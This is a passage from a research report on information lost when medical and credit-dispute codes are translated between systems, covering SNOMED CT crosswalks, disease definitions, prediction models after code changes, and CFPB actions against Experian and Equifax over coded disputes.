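OHDSI's crosswalk has much higher coverage. Hao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy*, found that the crosswalk provided a SNOMED CT target for 97,126 of 99,130 ICD-10 codes and 17,268 of 17,564 ICD-9 codes, or about 98% of each.

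The two crosswalks follow different rules for codes without an exact match. Nestor and colleagues used the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a National Library of Medicine database that links medical vocabularies by giving terms with the same meaning a shared identifier. *Implications of mappings between International Classification of Diseases clinical diagnosis codes*, for example, linked an ICD code to a term in another vocabulary only if both had the same identifier. A crosswalk made this way contains mostly synonyms, which probably explains why specialists approved of nearly every match.

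OHDSI also accepts mappings that replace a code with a more general one, which Vanderbilt's *Mapping of Concepts*, a guide to OMOP, calls "uphill" mappings. One such mapping changed an evaluation for a liver transplant to "patient encounter status". These mappings increase coverage, but specialists would probably give many of them lower ratings.

Uphill mappings are unlikely to explain the whole gap, since OHDSI labels as exact 83% of the mappings it has assessed. UMLS may not link some codes that do have an equivalent. OHDSI says UMLS crosswalks are sometimes incomplete or ambiguous, whereas its own staff choose an official target for each code. In *Developing a SNOMED CT–Based Value Set to Document Symptoms and Diagnoses*, an automatic search found SNOMED CT equivalents for 63% of 827 terms, while two people working by hand found them for 91% and 85%. Coverage therefore depends on the method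 and on what counts as a match, as well as on which codes SNOMED CT contains.

### Comparing labels and counting patients

Hripcsak and colleagues' study of nine definitions and the kidney study both used records from Columbia and NewYork-Presbyterian, so a difference between hospitals cannot explain any difference in their results. The results for SNOMED CT are compatible, since Hripcsak and colleagues found few misclassified patients and the kidney specialists found almost no loss of meaning among the codes that had a match. The high share of poor ratings in the kidney study was for Phecodes, which Hripcsak and colleagues did not test.

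The units also differ. In the kidney study, every pair of labels counted equally, so a code given to two patients mattered as much as one given to thousands. In the study of nine definitions, a rare code could affect only a few patients. A crosswalk that translated common diagnoses well and rare ones badly could therefore have a high share of poor labels and still select almost all the right patients.

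A translated rule will select exactly the same patients, even if the Phecode's label is much too vague, when the original rule looks for one ICD code and no other code in the records maps to the same Phecode. This might be true of some of the 20 codes that were alone in their Phecode, but Nestor and colleagues counted only kidney-related codes, and a broad Phecode could also contain codes unrelated to the kidney.

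Labels are also not enough to determine how much merging codes affects a particular rule, because the least-error formula requires the number of patients with each source code.

### Codes that split in two or more

Splitting one source term into several codes can cause errors even when every label is accurate. *Data model harmonization for the All Of Us Research Program* reports that about 14,000 source terms in the project's vocabularies each become between two and five OMOP codes. For example, three codes replace V37.0, so a study comparing live births with stillbirths could count the same multiple birth in both groups.

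Splitting one code into several can also add a fact that nobody recorded. For example, the ICD-9 code for childhood obesity becomes a SNOMED CT code for childhood obesity and a separate observation, "weight greater than 97th percentile". Someone who later reads the observation might assume that a nurse weighed the child and compared the result with a growth chart.

Splits, where one code is translated into several, caused no errors in the nine definitions. One ICD-9 code for uncontrolled type 1 diabetes became both "type 1 diabetes mellitus" and "type 1 diabetes mellitus uncontrolled", but the first already includes the second. Software developers may not be able to prevent more serious cases. HL7's *FHIR to OMOP FHIR IG*, a guide to converting records between the two formats, treats a code with several standard targets in the same domain as a problem with OHDSI's vocabulary, outside the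 scope of the conversion.

### Comorbidity scores that hide changes

Larger studies have also found close agreement overall, but bigger differences for some diseases. Fortin, Reps and Ryan (2022), in *Adaptation and validation of a coding algorithm for the Charlson Comorbidity Index*, translated the Charlson index's 17 categories of illness from ICD to SNOMED CT. They converted each ICD list automatically and translated the result back to ICD, and clinical experts reviewed every SNOMED CT code involved in a disagreement.

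The team compared the two versions on insurance records for 1.1 million hospital patients from 2013 and 1.6 million from 2018. The SNOMED CT version gave slightly higher average scores. Among Medicaid patients in 2013, for example, the average was 3.60 with ICD and 3.75 with SNOMED CT. The two versions predicted death within a year about equally well, with AUROCs in that group of 0.723 for ICD and 0.725 for SNOMED CT.

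Individual categories changed more, as these counts from the same 328,740 Medicaid patients show:

| Category | Patients found with ICD | Patients found with SNOMED CT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia | 26,351 | 36,021 | +37% |
| Diabetes with chronic complications | 54,233 | 66,637 | +23% |
| Kidney disease | 65,131 | 69,341 | +6% |
| Heart attack | 42,067 | 42,067 | 0% |

Fortin and colleagues concluded that none of the differences was significant, because they used a measure that compares the difference with how much patients vary. The extra 9,670 people with dementia are 3% of all the patients, which was below the study's threshold. That measure is reasonable for researchers adjusting for patients' general health, but a hospital that used the dementia list to choose patients for home visits would have to plan for over a third more patients. In the 2018 Medicaid records, which used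 ICD-10, the difference for dementia was only 4%.

The two versions disagreed on about 13% of the ICD codes, mostly because several codes shared a SNOMED CT target. The experts considered 138 of the 560 codes affected by such mergers relevant to the disease, so not every disagreement was a mistake. They considered the other 422 irrelevant. One relevant addition was a code for migraine that had led to a stroke, which the ICD list for diseases of the brain's blood vessels had left out. Irrelevant additions included kidney disease from drug-induced diabetes, which shared a target with kidney disease from other kinds of diabetes.

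Some errors came from a poor choice of target code. The crosswalk mapped an ICD-10 code for heart and kidney disease with heart failure to a SNOMED CT code that omits heart failure. A more accurate SNOMED CT code existed, so OHDSI could correct the mapping without losing any meaning.

Careful review appears to have helped considerably. In earlier comparisons of OHDSI's previous SNOMED CT version of the index with the ICD version, there were several categories for which more than 5% of the study population was included under only one version.

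### Disease definitions in the UK

British general practitioners recorded diagnoses in Read codes for decades before moving to SNOMED CT. Elkheder, Gonzalez-Izquierdo and colleagues (2022), in *Translating and evaluating historic phenotyping algorithms using SNOMED CT*, tested whether SNOMED CT definitions would find the same people as existing Read lists in a sample of 500,000 patients. They used three measures:

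Precision = correctly selected patients / all selected patients

Recall = correctly selected patients / all patients on the Read list

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For diabetes, asthma and heart failure, F1 was always above 0.93, where 1 is perfect, but a definition with a high F1 can still miss many patients. The simplest diabetes definition used the SNOMED CT code for diabetes and all the codes below it, except those for diabetes during pregnancy. Its precision was 0.999 and its recall was 0.880, for an F1 of 0.936. It missed about 3,400 of the 28,233 patients found with Read codes, an error rate of about 12% by the measure in the study of nine definitions.

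A keyword search produced a longer list of codes with a recall of 0.941, but its precision fell to 0.921. This may be partly because the list included a code for diabetes screening, which added 1,820 patients, some of whom may have tested negative.

The researchers then tried to represent each of 276 diseases with a single SNOMED CT code and the codes linked to it. They found a suitable code for 257. F1 was above 0.9 for 135 of these, and for 29 the new codes selected exactly the same patients as before. The diseases without a suitable code included catch-alls such as "other hemolytic anemia", which a Read list defines partly by what it leaves out.

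These results reflect more than translation, because the team also replaced a hand-picked list with a branch of the hierarchy. For example, the SNOMED CT branch for bronchiectasis, a disease of damaged and widened airways, includes Kartagener syndrome, a rare inherited disorder. The Read list did not include it. Elkheder and colleagues treated the Read lists as correct, so they counted the addition as an error, though a doctor might prefer the new definition.

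### Missing links in the hierarchy

A rule can miss most of the patients it should select even when every code has an excellent translation. In the September 2023 US edition of SNOMED CT, "osteoarthritis of knee" was not classified under "arthritis of knee", although osteoarthritis is a type of arthritis. Hao and colleagues searched the records of about seven million Americans for arthritis of the knee and everything classified under it. They found 47,552 patients, but would have found 660,907 if the missing link had been in place.

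The search had a recall of 7%, so it missed 93% of the patients it should have found. A specialist who compared labels would have seen nothing wrong, because knee osteoarthritis has the same name in ICD-10 and SNOMED CT. The mistake was in the hierarchy that the rule used to build its value set. Someone listing the codes by hand could have avoided the mistake only by noticing that osteoarthritis was missing.

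Wrong links make searches return too many patients. "Metabolic encephalopathy", a brain disorder caused by a chemical imbalance, was incorrectly classified under "toxic metabolic encephalopathy". A search for the toxic form found 192,904 patients, but would have found only 68,056 without that link.

Hao and colleagues examined 407 missing links and 48 wrong links that experts had confirmed in earlier research. They found that missing links significantly reduced recall and wrong links significantly reduced precision. But recall and precision cannot exceed 1, and the researchers tested only whether the typical value was below 1, so even a very small loss could produce a significant result. Many of the losses were small. For example, one missing link about breast inflammation would have added only 34 patients to a search that already found 60,238.

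Searches for broader concepts also tend to lose less recall. Across "arthritis of knee" and all the concepts above it, the missing link reduced average recall only to 0.87. As in the nine disease definitions, a broad search could find the same patients through other codes.

By September 2023, SNOMED CT's maintainers had added 368 of the 812 missing hierarchy links that earlier studies had identified. Many others probably remain undiscovered. In one of those studies, a program suggested 3,228 missing links, and a physician confirmed 89 of a random sample of 100.

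## Prediction models after a change of codes, 2019–2026

An alert or a disease definition lists the codes it depends on, so a person can compare that list with the codes doctors now use. A prediction model also depends on codes, but the weight of each code is learned from old records, and few users ever look at the weights. If a hospital replaces a code, the model usually still produces a risk score for every patient, and the score does not show that an input is missing.

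### How a model uses codes

The simplest models have one column for each code. A patient's entry in that column is 1 if the record contains the code and 0 if it doesn't. Logistic regression, a common type of model, gives each column a weight and calculates the patient's risk p from the weighted sum:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Here x₁ is the patient's entry in the first column, b₁ is that column's weight, and b₀ sets the risk for a patient with none of the codes. Suppose b₀ is −3 and the weight for heart failure is 1.5. The model gives a risk of 18% for a patient whose only listed code is heart failure and 5% for a patient with no listed codes. If the hospital then replaces the heart failure code, the old column contains 0 for every new patient, and a patient with only heart failure gets a risk of 5%. A zero can mean that the patient does not have heart failure or that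 nobody uses the code any more, but the formula treats both the same way. The new code doesn't help, because the model either has no column for it or has one that was always zero during training.

Models for intensive care also use measurements, often with three columns for each: the latest value, whether anyone took the measurement in the past hour, and the time since the last one. If a new record system gives heart rate a different item number, the old columns record the patient's heart rate as unmeasured. The apparent lack of testing can also distort the score, because doctors tend to order more tests for patients who worry them. A very sick patient with a full set of results under new codes can resemble someone whose doctors saw no reason to test.

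Larger models have the same weakness. CLMBR-T-base, trained on Stanford hospital records, has a fixed vocabulary of the 65,536 most frequent entries in those records and ignores everything else. *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026) notes that the model uses SNOMED CT for diagnoses, so researchers with ICD records cannot use it without extensive translation.

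### A new record system in 2008

In 2008, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston changed the record system in its intensive care units. The new system used new names and numbers for every measurement. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045.

Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, used the change to test whether models trained on old records still work for later patients. Their data came from the MIMIC-III database, which covers 2001 to 2012 and hides the true dates to protect patients' privacy. Because the dates were hidden, researchers had usually split the patients at random, which gave their models training examples from both record systems. Nestor's team got permission to use the real years.

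The models used the first 24 hours of 21,877 intensive care stays to predict whether the patient would die in the unit. For each year from 2003, the researchers trained the models on all earlier years and tested them on that year's patients. One version of the models used the 181 original items. For another, clinical experts grouped the items into 68 concepts, such as heart rate, and converted the values to common units. The table compares these two versions. The "largest drop" is the AUROC in the first test year minus the lowest AUROC in any later year.

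| Model | Average AUROC, original items | Average AUROC, grouped items | Largest drop, original items | Largest drop, grouped items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (neural network) | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (neural network) | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

With the original items, performance fell sharply in 2008. Retraining every year did not fix this quickly, because most of the training data still came from the old system. Only GRU-D, which has a built-in method for handling missing values, began to recover, after about two years of new data. Performance dropped less for predictions of whether a patient would stay longer than three days. On that task, the random forest lost 0.10 with the original items and 0.03 with the grouped ones.

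A conventional test, which splits the patients at random, would have hidden most of this. With the original items, the random forest scored 0.82 on such a test but averaged 0.76 over the real sequence of years. With grouped items, it scored 0.86 and 0.85.

Grouping probably helped both by connecting the old and new item numbers and by filling gaps in the data. Combining items that measure the same thing reduced the share of missing values from about 91% to 78%. The random forest improved even in the random split, where the change of system mattered less. The team also tried automatic methods. Compressing the columns mathematically gave worse results than leaving them alone. Grouping items by matching their descriptions to UMLS terms helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat, but the other two models' performance did not recover. The experts' groups worked best, but they apply only to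 this database, so another hospital would have to write its own.

### Sepsis models and the ICD switch

The same Boston hospital later provided a test of what happens when diagnosis codes change. In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022) worked with the news outlet STAT to study models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals were using commercial sepsis models from the companies Epic and Dascena, but neither company had made its model public, so the researchers built their own from the companies' published lists of inputs. Epic's list had more than 40 inputs, including laboratory results, drugs and chronic illnesses, while Dascena's had six vital signs and the patient's age.

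The models used 24 hours of data to predict sepsis six hours in advance. The researchers trained them on patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested them on other patients from those years and from later periods. To measure the effect of the switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in October 2015, they also trained versions without the nine inputs that depended on ICD codes, such as diabetes and heart failure. The table gives the average AUROC over three runs.

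| Inputs | Model | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's list | Neural network | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Epic's list | Logistic regression | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Epic's list without ICD codes | Neural network | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Epic's list without ICD codes | Logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
| Dascena's list | Neural network | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
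| Dascena's list | Logistic regression | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.640 |

The score of the neural network with Epic's full list fell sharply in the period that included the ICD switch and ended up little better than chance. The version without ICD codes had no such drop. Yang and colleagues concluded that the switch was a major cause of the decline. That explanation fits the neural network well but not logistic regression, whose score fell by about 0.08 with or without the ICD codes.

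The loss of useful information also can't fully explain the neural network's collapse. In a random split of all the years, the network scored 0.787 with the ICD codes and 0.783 without them, so the diagnoses added almost nothing. If they had just disappeared after 2015, the network should have done about as well as the version that never had them. It scored 0.525, while that version scored 0.671, so the changed inputs must have made its other information less useful.

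The researchers did not test how this happened, but the ICD-10 codes may have had their own columns, which contained only zeros in the training years. The part of the network that handled diagnoses rescaled its inputs according to how much they had varied in training. A column that never varied could produce a very large number the first time it contained a 1, and that number could outweigh the rest of the patient's data. In a logistic model without this rescaling, an unused column would probably have only a small, arbitrary weight. If this explanation is right, an unfamiliar code can distort a prediction more than a missing one.

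Five of the six models lost at least 0.04 over the decade, so something besides ICD codes also changed. Doctors took fewer samples for infection in the first ten hours of intensive care, and screening tests for MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium, fell by 86%. The study's definition of sepsis depends partly on when doctors take such samples, and the average apparent onset of sepsis moved from nine hours to 12. The models therefore had to predict a somewhat different event from the one in their training data.

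The results do not show how Epic's or Dascena's own products performed. The researchers could not find out exactly which ICD codes Epic used for each diagnosis, and a hospital might have retrained its model after the switch. They also applied no crosswalk, so the study measures what happens when nobody translates the new codes. A bad translation could have quite different effects.

Researchers tested models across the same switch at Stanford, where the hospital had translated its records into OMOP. They trained the models on patients from 2009 to 2012 and tested them on patients up to 2021. On the tasks where performance declined, *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* reports an average AUROC loss of 7% for logistic regression and 3% for a large pretrained model after five to nine years. Neither model's performance collapsed as the Boston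 network's did, but the hospitals, models and predictions all differed, so the comparison can't show how much of the benefit came from translation.

### Learning a mapping from patients' records

A hospital can avoid retraining its model by translating its new codes into the ones the model already uses. But some hospitals have private code lists with no crosswalk. In *AutoMap*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) designed a way to learn the translation from patients' records.

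Their method represents each code as a vector, a list of numbers calculated from the other codes that appear with it. Codes that occur in similar patients get similar vectors. The original model has its own vectors for the old codes, so the method looks for a matrix W that converts a new code's vector into the old system:

converted vector = new vector × W

The method finds W in stages, from broad groups of codes to individual ones, because choosing among thousands of codes at once would be difficult. For example, one ICD-9 code for a language disorder after a stroke corresponds to five ICD-10 codes. To find them, the method first matches circulatory diseases in ICD-9 to those in ICD-10, then diseases of the brain's blood vessels, then individual codes. Finally, it adjusts W to improve predictions for a small number of patients whose outcomes the hospital knows.

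The researchers tested this with 100 such patients at each new site. The table shows how well one of their models predicted death. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, which are higher when a model finds the patients who die without flagging many who survive. A model that guessed at random would score roughly the share of patients who die, so scores in different rows are not comparable.

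| Change of codes | New model trained on 100 patients | AutoMap with 100 patients | New model trained on all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between ICD-9 and ICD-10 | 0.174 | 0.271 | 0.265 |
| ICD-9 in the Midwest to ICD-10 in the South | 0.143 | 0.199 | 0.258 |
| Diagnosis codes to drug codes | 0.470 | 0.590 | 0.715 |

AutoMap nearly always predicted death better than a new model trained on the same 100 patients, but its advantage over other ways of learning a mapping was smaller. An earlier technique for matching words between languages did slightly better than AutoMap for the model in the table, but AutoMap did better for the other four models. Most of AutoMap's success came from matching broad groups of codes. Without the final adjustment, it scored 0.268 on the change between ICD-9 and ICD-10, but this fell to 0.205 when the researchers also replaced the medical hierarchy with a random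 one.

The translations were much less accurate than these predictions suggest. For about a third of the ICD codes, the correct match was not among AutoMap's ten closest candidates. A model can still predict death well from the wrong code if patients with that code have a similar risk of dying. The test with drug codes is an extreme example, because no drug code means the same as a diagnosis. AutoMap found drugs that gave similar information about survival, which is enough for predicting death but would be useless for a rule that needs the patient's diagnosis.

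### Shared representations across hospitals

A group of hospitals can also build one set of vectors for all their codes. In *Representation learning to advance multi-institutional studies with electronic health record data*, Zhou, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this for six US institutions and Bordeaux University Hospital in France. The seven institutions together had 50,738 distinct codes, of which 69% were not in the standard lists the researchers used. That share was 78% in Bordeaux and zero at two of the US institutions.

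Each hospital supplied a table of how often pairs of codes appeared together, so none had to share individual patients' records. The researchers combined these tables with published medical relationships and GPT-4's judgments of which codes were related. Standard codes in use at several hospitals served as fixed points for placing the local ones.

To check the result, the team used the vectors to match the US Department of Veterans Affairs' local laboratory codes to LOINC. The closest LOINC code was correct 74.2% of the time, compared with at most 62.2% for the other methods. The correct code was among the ten closest 90.7% of the time. The method is therefore useful for suggesting matches to a human reviewer, but a hospital that accepted every first choice would mistranslate about a quarter of these codes.

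The researchers also used the vectors to divide Alzheimer's patients at three US institutions into groups whose disease progressed quickly or slowly. At the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, the median time before patients entered a nursing home was 37 months in the fast group and 86 months in the slow group. At Mass General Brigham, it was 44 months and 106 months. Models that used the shared vectors predicted nursing home admission better than those that used the original codes, both within an institution and when the researchers applied them at another.

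These tests involved only American patients. Bordeaux helped to build the vectors, and the team checked how well the vectors matched Bordeaux's procedure codes, but did not test a prediction model there. The share of Alzheimer's patients in the fast group ranged from 34% to 59% across institutions, which could reflect real differences among their patients or remaining differences in how the institutions record illness.

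### A US heart-disease model in Germany

In a Berlin study, *Transferability of a US claims-based machine learning model for ATTRwt-CM identification*, Muratovic-Colic, Hübner and colleagues (2026) tested a US model on German patients, whose records use ICD-10-GM, the German version of ICD-10. American researchers had trained the model, a random forest, to find likely cases of wild-type transthyretin amyloidosis from 1,872 features based on ICD-10-CM, the US version. In this rare disease, misfolded protein builds up in the heart. Doctors easily mistake it for ordinary heart failure, and treatment works better if it starts early.

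The German and US code lists have the same origin, so translation looked manageable. Of 946 German codes in the hospital's amyloidosis registry, 721 had an exact match in the US list. The team matched another 119 by their first three characters and the remaining 106 by hand, and doctors checked the inexact matches. Some of these matches lost detail. For example, a code for a particular drug-resistant infection became "bacterial infection of unspecified site".

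Many American codes had no German counterpart, and this was the larger problem. Only 640 of the model's 1,872 features, or 34%, appeared in the translated registry data. Six of the ten most important features, including several detailed types of heart failure, were missing from the German list. The model could not represent an unavailable feature, so the researchers had to enter it as absent, as if a doctor had ruled it out. Muratovic-Colic and colleagues describe this as misleading.

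| Patients | With the disease | Without a diagnosis of it | AUROC | Cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Medicine, US | 261 | 39,393 | 0.80 | 64% |
| Berlin registry, 640 features | 76 | 44 | 0.68 | 53% |
| Berlin registry and questionnaire study, 54 features | 76 | 359 | 0.47 | 18% |

The last row includes patients from a study that had collected diagnoses by questionnaire, so the researchers kept only the 54 features available for both groups. The model then did no better than chance. The first two rows don't isolate the effect of translation either. The Berlin sample was small and came from a specialist center, so its patients without the disease were not typical of people with heart failure. Germany also has no specific code for this form of amyloidosis, and doctors record it under either of two broader codes. The table uses one of them to define a case. With the other,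 the AUROC in the registry fell to 0.57.

The model in the Boston sepsis study lost an input because nobody translated the codes. The model in this Berlin study lost one even though doctors reviewed the translation, because they could not supply a distinction that German doctors had never recorded.

### Models that use code descriptions

Newer models use the text description of each code instead of a fixed code list. They can therefore process "chronic atrial fibrillation" whatever its code number, as long as the description is understandable. *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model* (2026) applies this approach to hospitals that keep records in different languages.

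Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders*, replaced the codes in each patient's record with their descriptions and used a general-purpose language model to turn the text into a vector. A logistic regression then predicted outcomes from the vector. They compared this method with CLMBR-T-base, the Stanford model. Both had an average AUROC of 0.769 on Stanford's own patients, and a simpler model that counted codes scored 0.777.

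The difference appeared on British data from UK Biobank, where the researchers could match only 16% of the 50,702 codes to the vocabulary of Stanford's model, CLMBR-T-base. That model scored 0.736, and the language model scored 0.751. When the researchers restricted the language model to the same 16% of codes, it scored 0.743, so about half of its advantage came from the extra codes. On the Stanford data, the language model took almost 22 hours to process what CLMBR-T-base processed in six minutes. The journal published an *Author Correction* to the paper in October 2026.

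*PORTER* (Guo, Vettese and colleagues, 2026), from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, reports a more controlled test in which only the wording of the patients' records changed. The team trained a model on records described with OMOP's standard names, then described the same records with the hospital's own names. Of the hundreds of thousands of descriptions, only two appeared in both versions. Across 74 prediction tasks, the model's average AUROC fell from 0.884 with the standard names to 0.848 with the hospital's. A conventional model trained on the hospital's own terms scored 0.873.

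The researchers repeated the test after replacing each description with random numbers, so that two names for the same drug had nothing in common. This version still scored 0.780, because test results and dates stayed the same and the researchers fitted a simple final classifier to the renamed records for each task. The meaning of the descriptions therefore added 0.068 to the score, and much of the model's performance did not depend on it.

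Models moved from Toronto to MIMIC, a set of records from Boston, gave a similar result. A model with a fixed vocabulary dropped 69% of the events in the MIMIC records, partly because each vocabulary entry combined a test with a range of results, and an unfamiliar combination counted as unknown. Its AUROC was still 0.810, against 0.823 for the model that used descriptions. Medical records are repetitive, and the remaining 31% of events were enough to rank most patients. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC could therefore fail to notice that the model was ignoring most of its data.

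A high AUROC also doesn't mean that the predicted risks are correct. For *Large Language Models Improve Transferability of Electronic Health Record-based Predictions* (2026), Kirchler, Ferro and colleagues trained a description-based model on British records and tested it in Finland and New York. According to *Semantic Models Improve EHR Risk Transfer*, a trade-press summary, users still need to recalibrate the model for each new population. Without recalibration, a hospital that treats everyone with a predicted risk above 10% could treat far too many patients or too few, even if the model ranks them perfectly.

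### Stable inputs and detailed inputs

Grouping codes made the Boston models more stable, but it also removed distinctions. The experts combined blood sugar readings from finger pricks, serum and whole blood into one glucose measurement. This is reasonable for predicting death. But if the hospital also had a rule to request a laboratory test whenever a finger-prick reading was dangerously low, software using the grouped data could not tell which low readings came from finger pricks.

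Whether a merger does harm depends on what the model predicts. If Y is the outcome, merging codes a and b loses nothing when patients with either code are equally likely to have that outcome:

P(Y | a) = P(Y | b)

The hypothetical hospital had 900 records of coma in type 1 diabetes and 100 in type 2. Suppose each record belongs to a different patient and 5% of patients in each group die. The merged code then gives the correct risk for everyone, and a model that predicts death can estimate that risk more precisely with the merged code than with separate ones. The standard error is about 2.2 percentage points with only the 100 type 2 patients, but about 0.7 with all 1,000 patients.

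The pump course requires a different prediction, which is whether a patient has type 1 diabetes. The probability is 100% under one original code and zero under the other, but 90% for everyone under the merged code. More data cannot improve that estimate. If the hospital tested its merged codes only by how well they predicted death, it would conclude that the merger had succeeded.

Merging codes can therefore cause problems when a hospital reuses data or vectors prepared for another purpose. Zhou and colleagues grouped ICD codes into Phecodes before they built their shared vectors. That suits broad research on Alzheimer's disease, but if a kidney clinic adopted the vectors, diseases with different treatments could already be merged into one code. The kidney specialists' poor ratings of many Phecode matches suggest this risk. Some training methods blur codes deliberately. *MedRep* (Kim and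 Lee, 2025) randomly replaces some codes in the training records with similar ones so that a model works better with codes that were not in its training data. This may also make the model less sensitive to small but important differences between codes.

Groups of codes are not always stable either. Someone has to add new codes to them, and their definitions can change. The number of heart attacks in one US payment category more than doubled in 2015 because the category's definition changed. A group protects a model from a change of codes only if its maintainers preserve its meaning.

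A model can also use the broad group and the detailed code together. The American amyloidosis model did this to some extent, since a patient with a specific heart failure code also counted as having heart failure in general. When the specific code was missing in Berlin, the general one could still contribute. *Hierarchical Modeling of ICD Codes in EHR Foundation Models* (2026) found that giving models the ICD hierarchy improved their predictions and could help when they were applied to a different dataset. The hierarchy helped more reliably on a different dataset when the researchers represented it as a network of linked codes than when they added the broader codes to each patient's record.

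## Credit disputes and disability claims decided through codes

Two US systems outside medicine also depend on codes that can lose important distinctions. One handles complaints about errors in credit reports, and the other estimates how many jobs an applicant for disability benefits could do. The evidence comes from regulators and courts rather than experiments, so it shows how the losses happen but rarely how often. People make many of the decisions in both systems, including the final decision on disability claims.

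### How a credit dispute becomes a code

Equifax, Experian and TransUnion each keep credit files on more than 200 million American adults. Lenders and debt collectors supply the information, and other lenders use it to decide whether to make a loan. Anyone who finds a mistake can dispute it with the credit bureau. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the bureau to investigate, usually within 30 days, and to send the lender "all relevant information" it received from the consumer.

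Consumers contacted the three credit bureaus about 8 million times in 2011 to dispute 32 to 38 million items, according to *Key Dimensions and Processes in the U.S. Credit Reporting System* (2012), a study by the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The credit bureaus themselves settled about 15% of disputes over accounts and sent the other 85% to lenders through an electronic network called e-OSCAR.

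The bureau sent each dispute on a standard form with one or two codes from a list of 29. That allows 435 descriptions, 29 with a single code and 406 with a pair. The form also had space for 255 characters of text, but only 26% of the forms contained any. If a consumer mailed in bank statements as proof, the bureau generally did not pass them on.

The lender's reply was also a choice from a short list. It could confirm the information, change it, delete it, or delete it because of fraud. Software carried the messages, but people did much of the work:

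| Step | Who or what does it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the code | The consumer for online disputes, and the bureau's staff for mail and phone disputes |
| Sending the form | e-OSCAR |
| Checking the account | Typically an employee of the lender, using the lender's electronic records |
| Updating the credit report | Mostly software at Equifax, following the lender's reply |

Over one 120-day period, lenders confirmed the original information in 22% of disputes and changed something in 61%. Many large lenders automatically send the latest balance whenever they receive a dispute, and the system counts this as a change, so the 61% figure does not measure how often consumers were right.

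The bureaus argued that the codes could summarize most disputes fairly and completely, which is plausible for simple complaints. In a third of disputes in late 2011, for example, the consumer claimed that the account belonged to someone else, and the bureau can use a short code to ask the lender to check that. Consumer advocates disagreed. The National Consumer Law Center's report *Automated Injustice Redux* (Wu, Best and Mancini, 2019) repeats the group's 2009 finding that the bureaus used the same four or five codes more than 80% of the time. But that could mean that most people have similar complaints or that the bureaus chose vague codes for different ones.

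### A settled debt reported as a status dispute

Suppose a man owed $5,000 and his lender agreed to accept $3,000 to settle the debt, but his credit report still shows $2,000 unpaid. The CFPB's *First Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Redress, Disgorgement, and Civil Money Penalties* (2025), from a lawsuit against Experian, explains what would happen if he disputed this online. Experian's website had no option for a settled debt and told people to choose "Account paid in full" whether they had paid everything or settled for less. Experian then translated that choice into code 106, which means only that the consumer disputes the account's status or history.

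e-OSCAR has a separate code for settlements, 010, and Experian's own staff used it for disputes that arrived by phone or mail. Someone who reported the same problem online could not get that code.

The man's dispute would lose detail twice. The website would group him with people who had paid in full, and code 106 would then group them all with everyone else who disputed an account's status. Experian could prevent the second loss by translating "Account paid in full" into a more specific code, but no translation could separate settled debts from those paid in full. The website would need another option to do that, or someone would have to read whatever else the man sent.

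A lender's employee who receives code 106 might look up the account, find the same $2,000 balance and confirm the report as accurate. With code 010, the employee would have a reason to look for a settlement agreement.

The CFPB alleges that Experian's staff also chose the wrong codes. Experian sometimes sent the code "Claims account closed" when consumers said they had paid a debt, and staff also used this code for accounts that the credit report already showed as closed. A better translation table would not prevent those mistakes.

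No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. The CFPB amended its complaint in August 2025, and the court refused to dismiss the case that October. The two sides were still gathering evidence after the court ruled on some of Experian's defenses in January 2026, according to the case summary in the CFPB's *Experian Information Solutions, Inc.*

Equifax settled a similar case without admitting or denying the findings. It processed about 765,000 disputes a month, and its online menu covered less than a quarter of the codes available internally. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) also faults Equifax for encouraging staff to use a small set of common, generic codes.

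No code existed for disputes about a false debt that reappeared on a credit report after the lender had agreed to delete it. This can happen, for example, when the lender has sold the debt to a collector that reports it again. Equifax coded such a dispute as if it were the first, and did not tell the lender or collector that the consumer had already won. The company that received the form would therefore have no reason to look for the earlier correction.

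The CFPB concluded that flaws in Equifax's dispute process and other technical failures had left errors in credit files "to the detriment of millions of consumers". The flaws in the dispute process also included ignored documents and missed deadlines, so the figure does not measure the harm caused by codes.

### Attaching documents to the code

In 2012, the bureaus said they did not forward documents because of technical limits, privacy, and the difficulty of telling whether a document was genuine. The bureaus began uploading documents to e-OSCAR at about the time of the CFPB's 2013 warning that lenders had to review all the information they received. A vague code now matters less, because the man with the settled debt can send his settlement agreement with it. The attachment serves the same purpose as the source code in an OMOP database.

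The documents consumers send with a dispute help only if someone reads them. A 2015 settlement with 31 state attorneys general required the credit bureaus to have an employee review these documents before refusing a correction. Wu and colleagues report that two years later, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that at least one bureau had failed to consider attached documents and had relied entirely on the lender. According to the order against Equifax, its staff did not review most of the documents that consumers submitted online, which violated the company's own policy. When staff did review documents, they rejected many reliable ones, for example because the documents showed only part of an account number.

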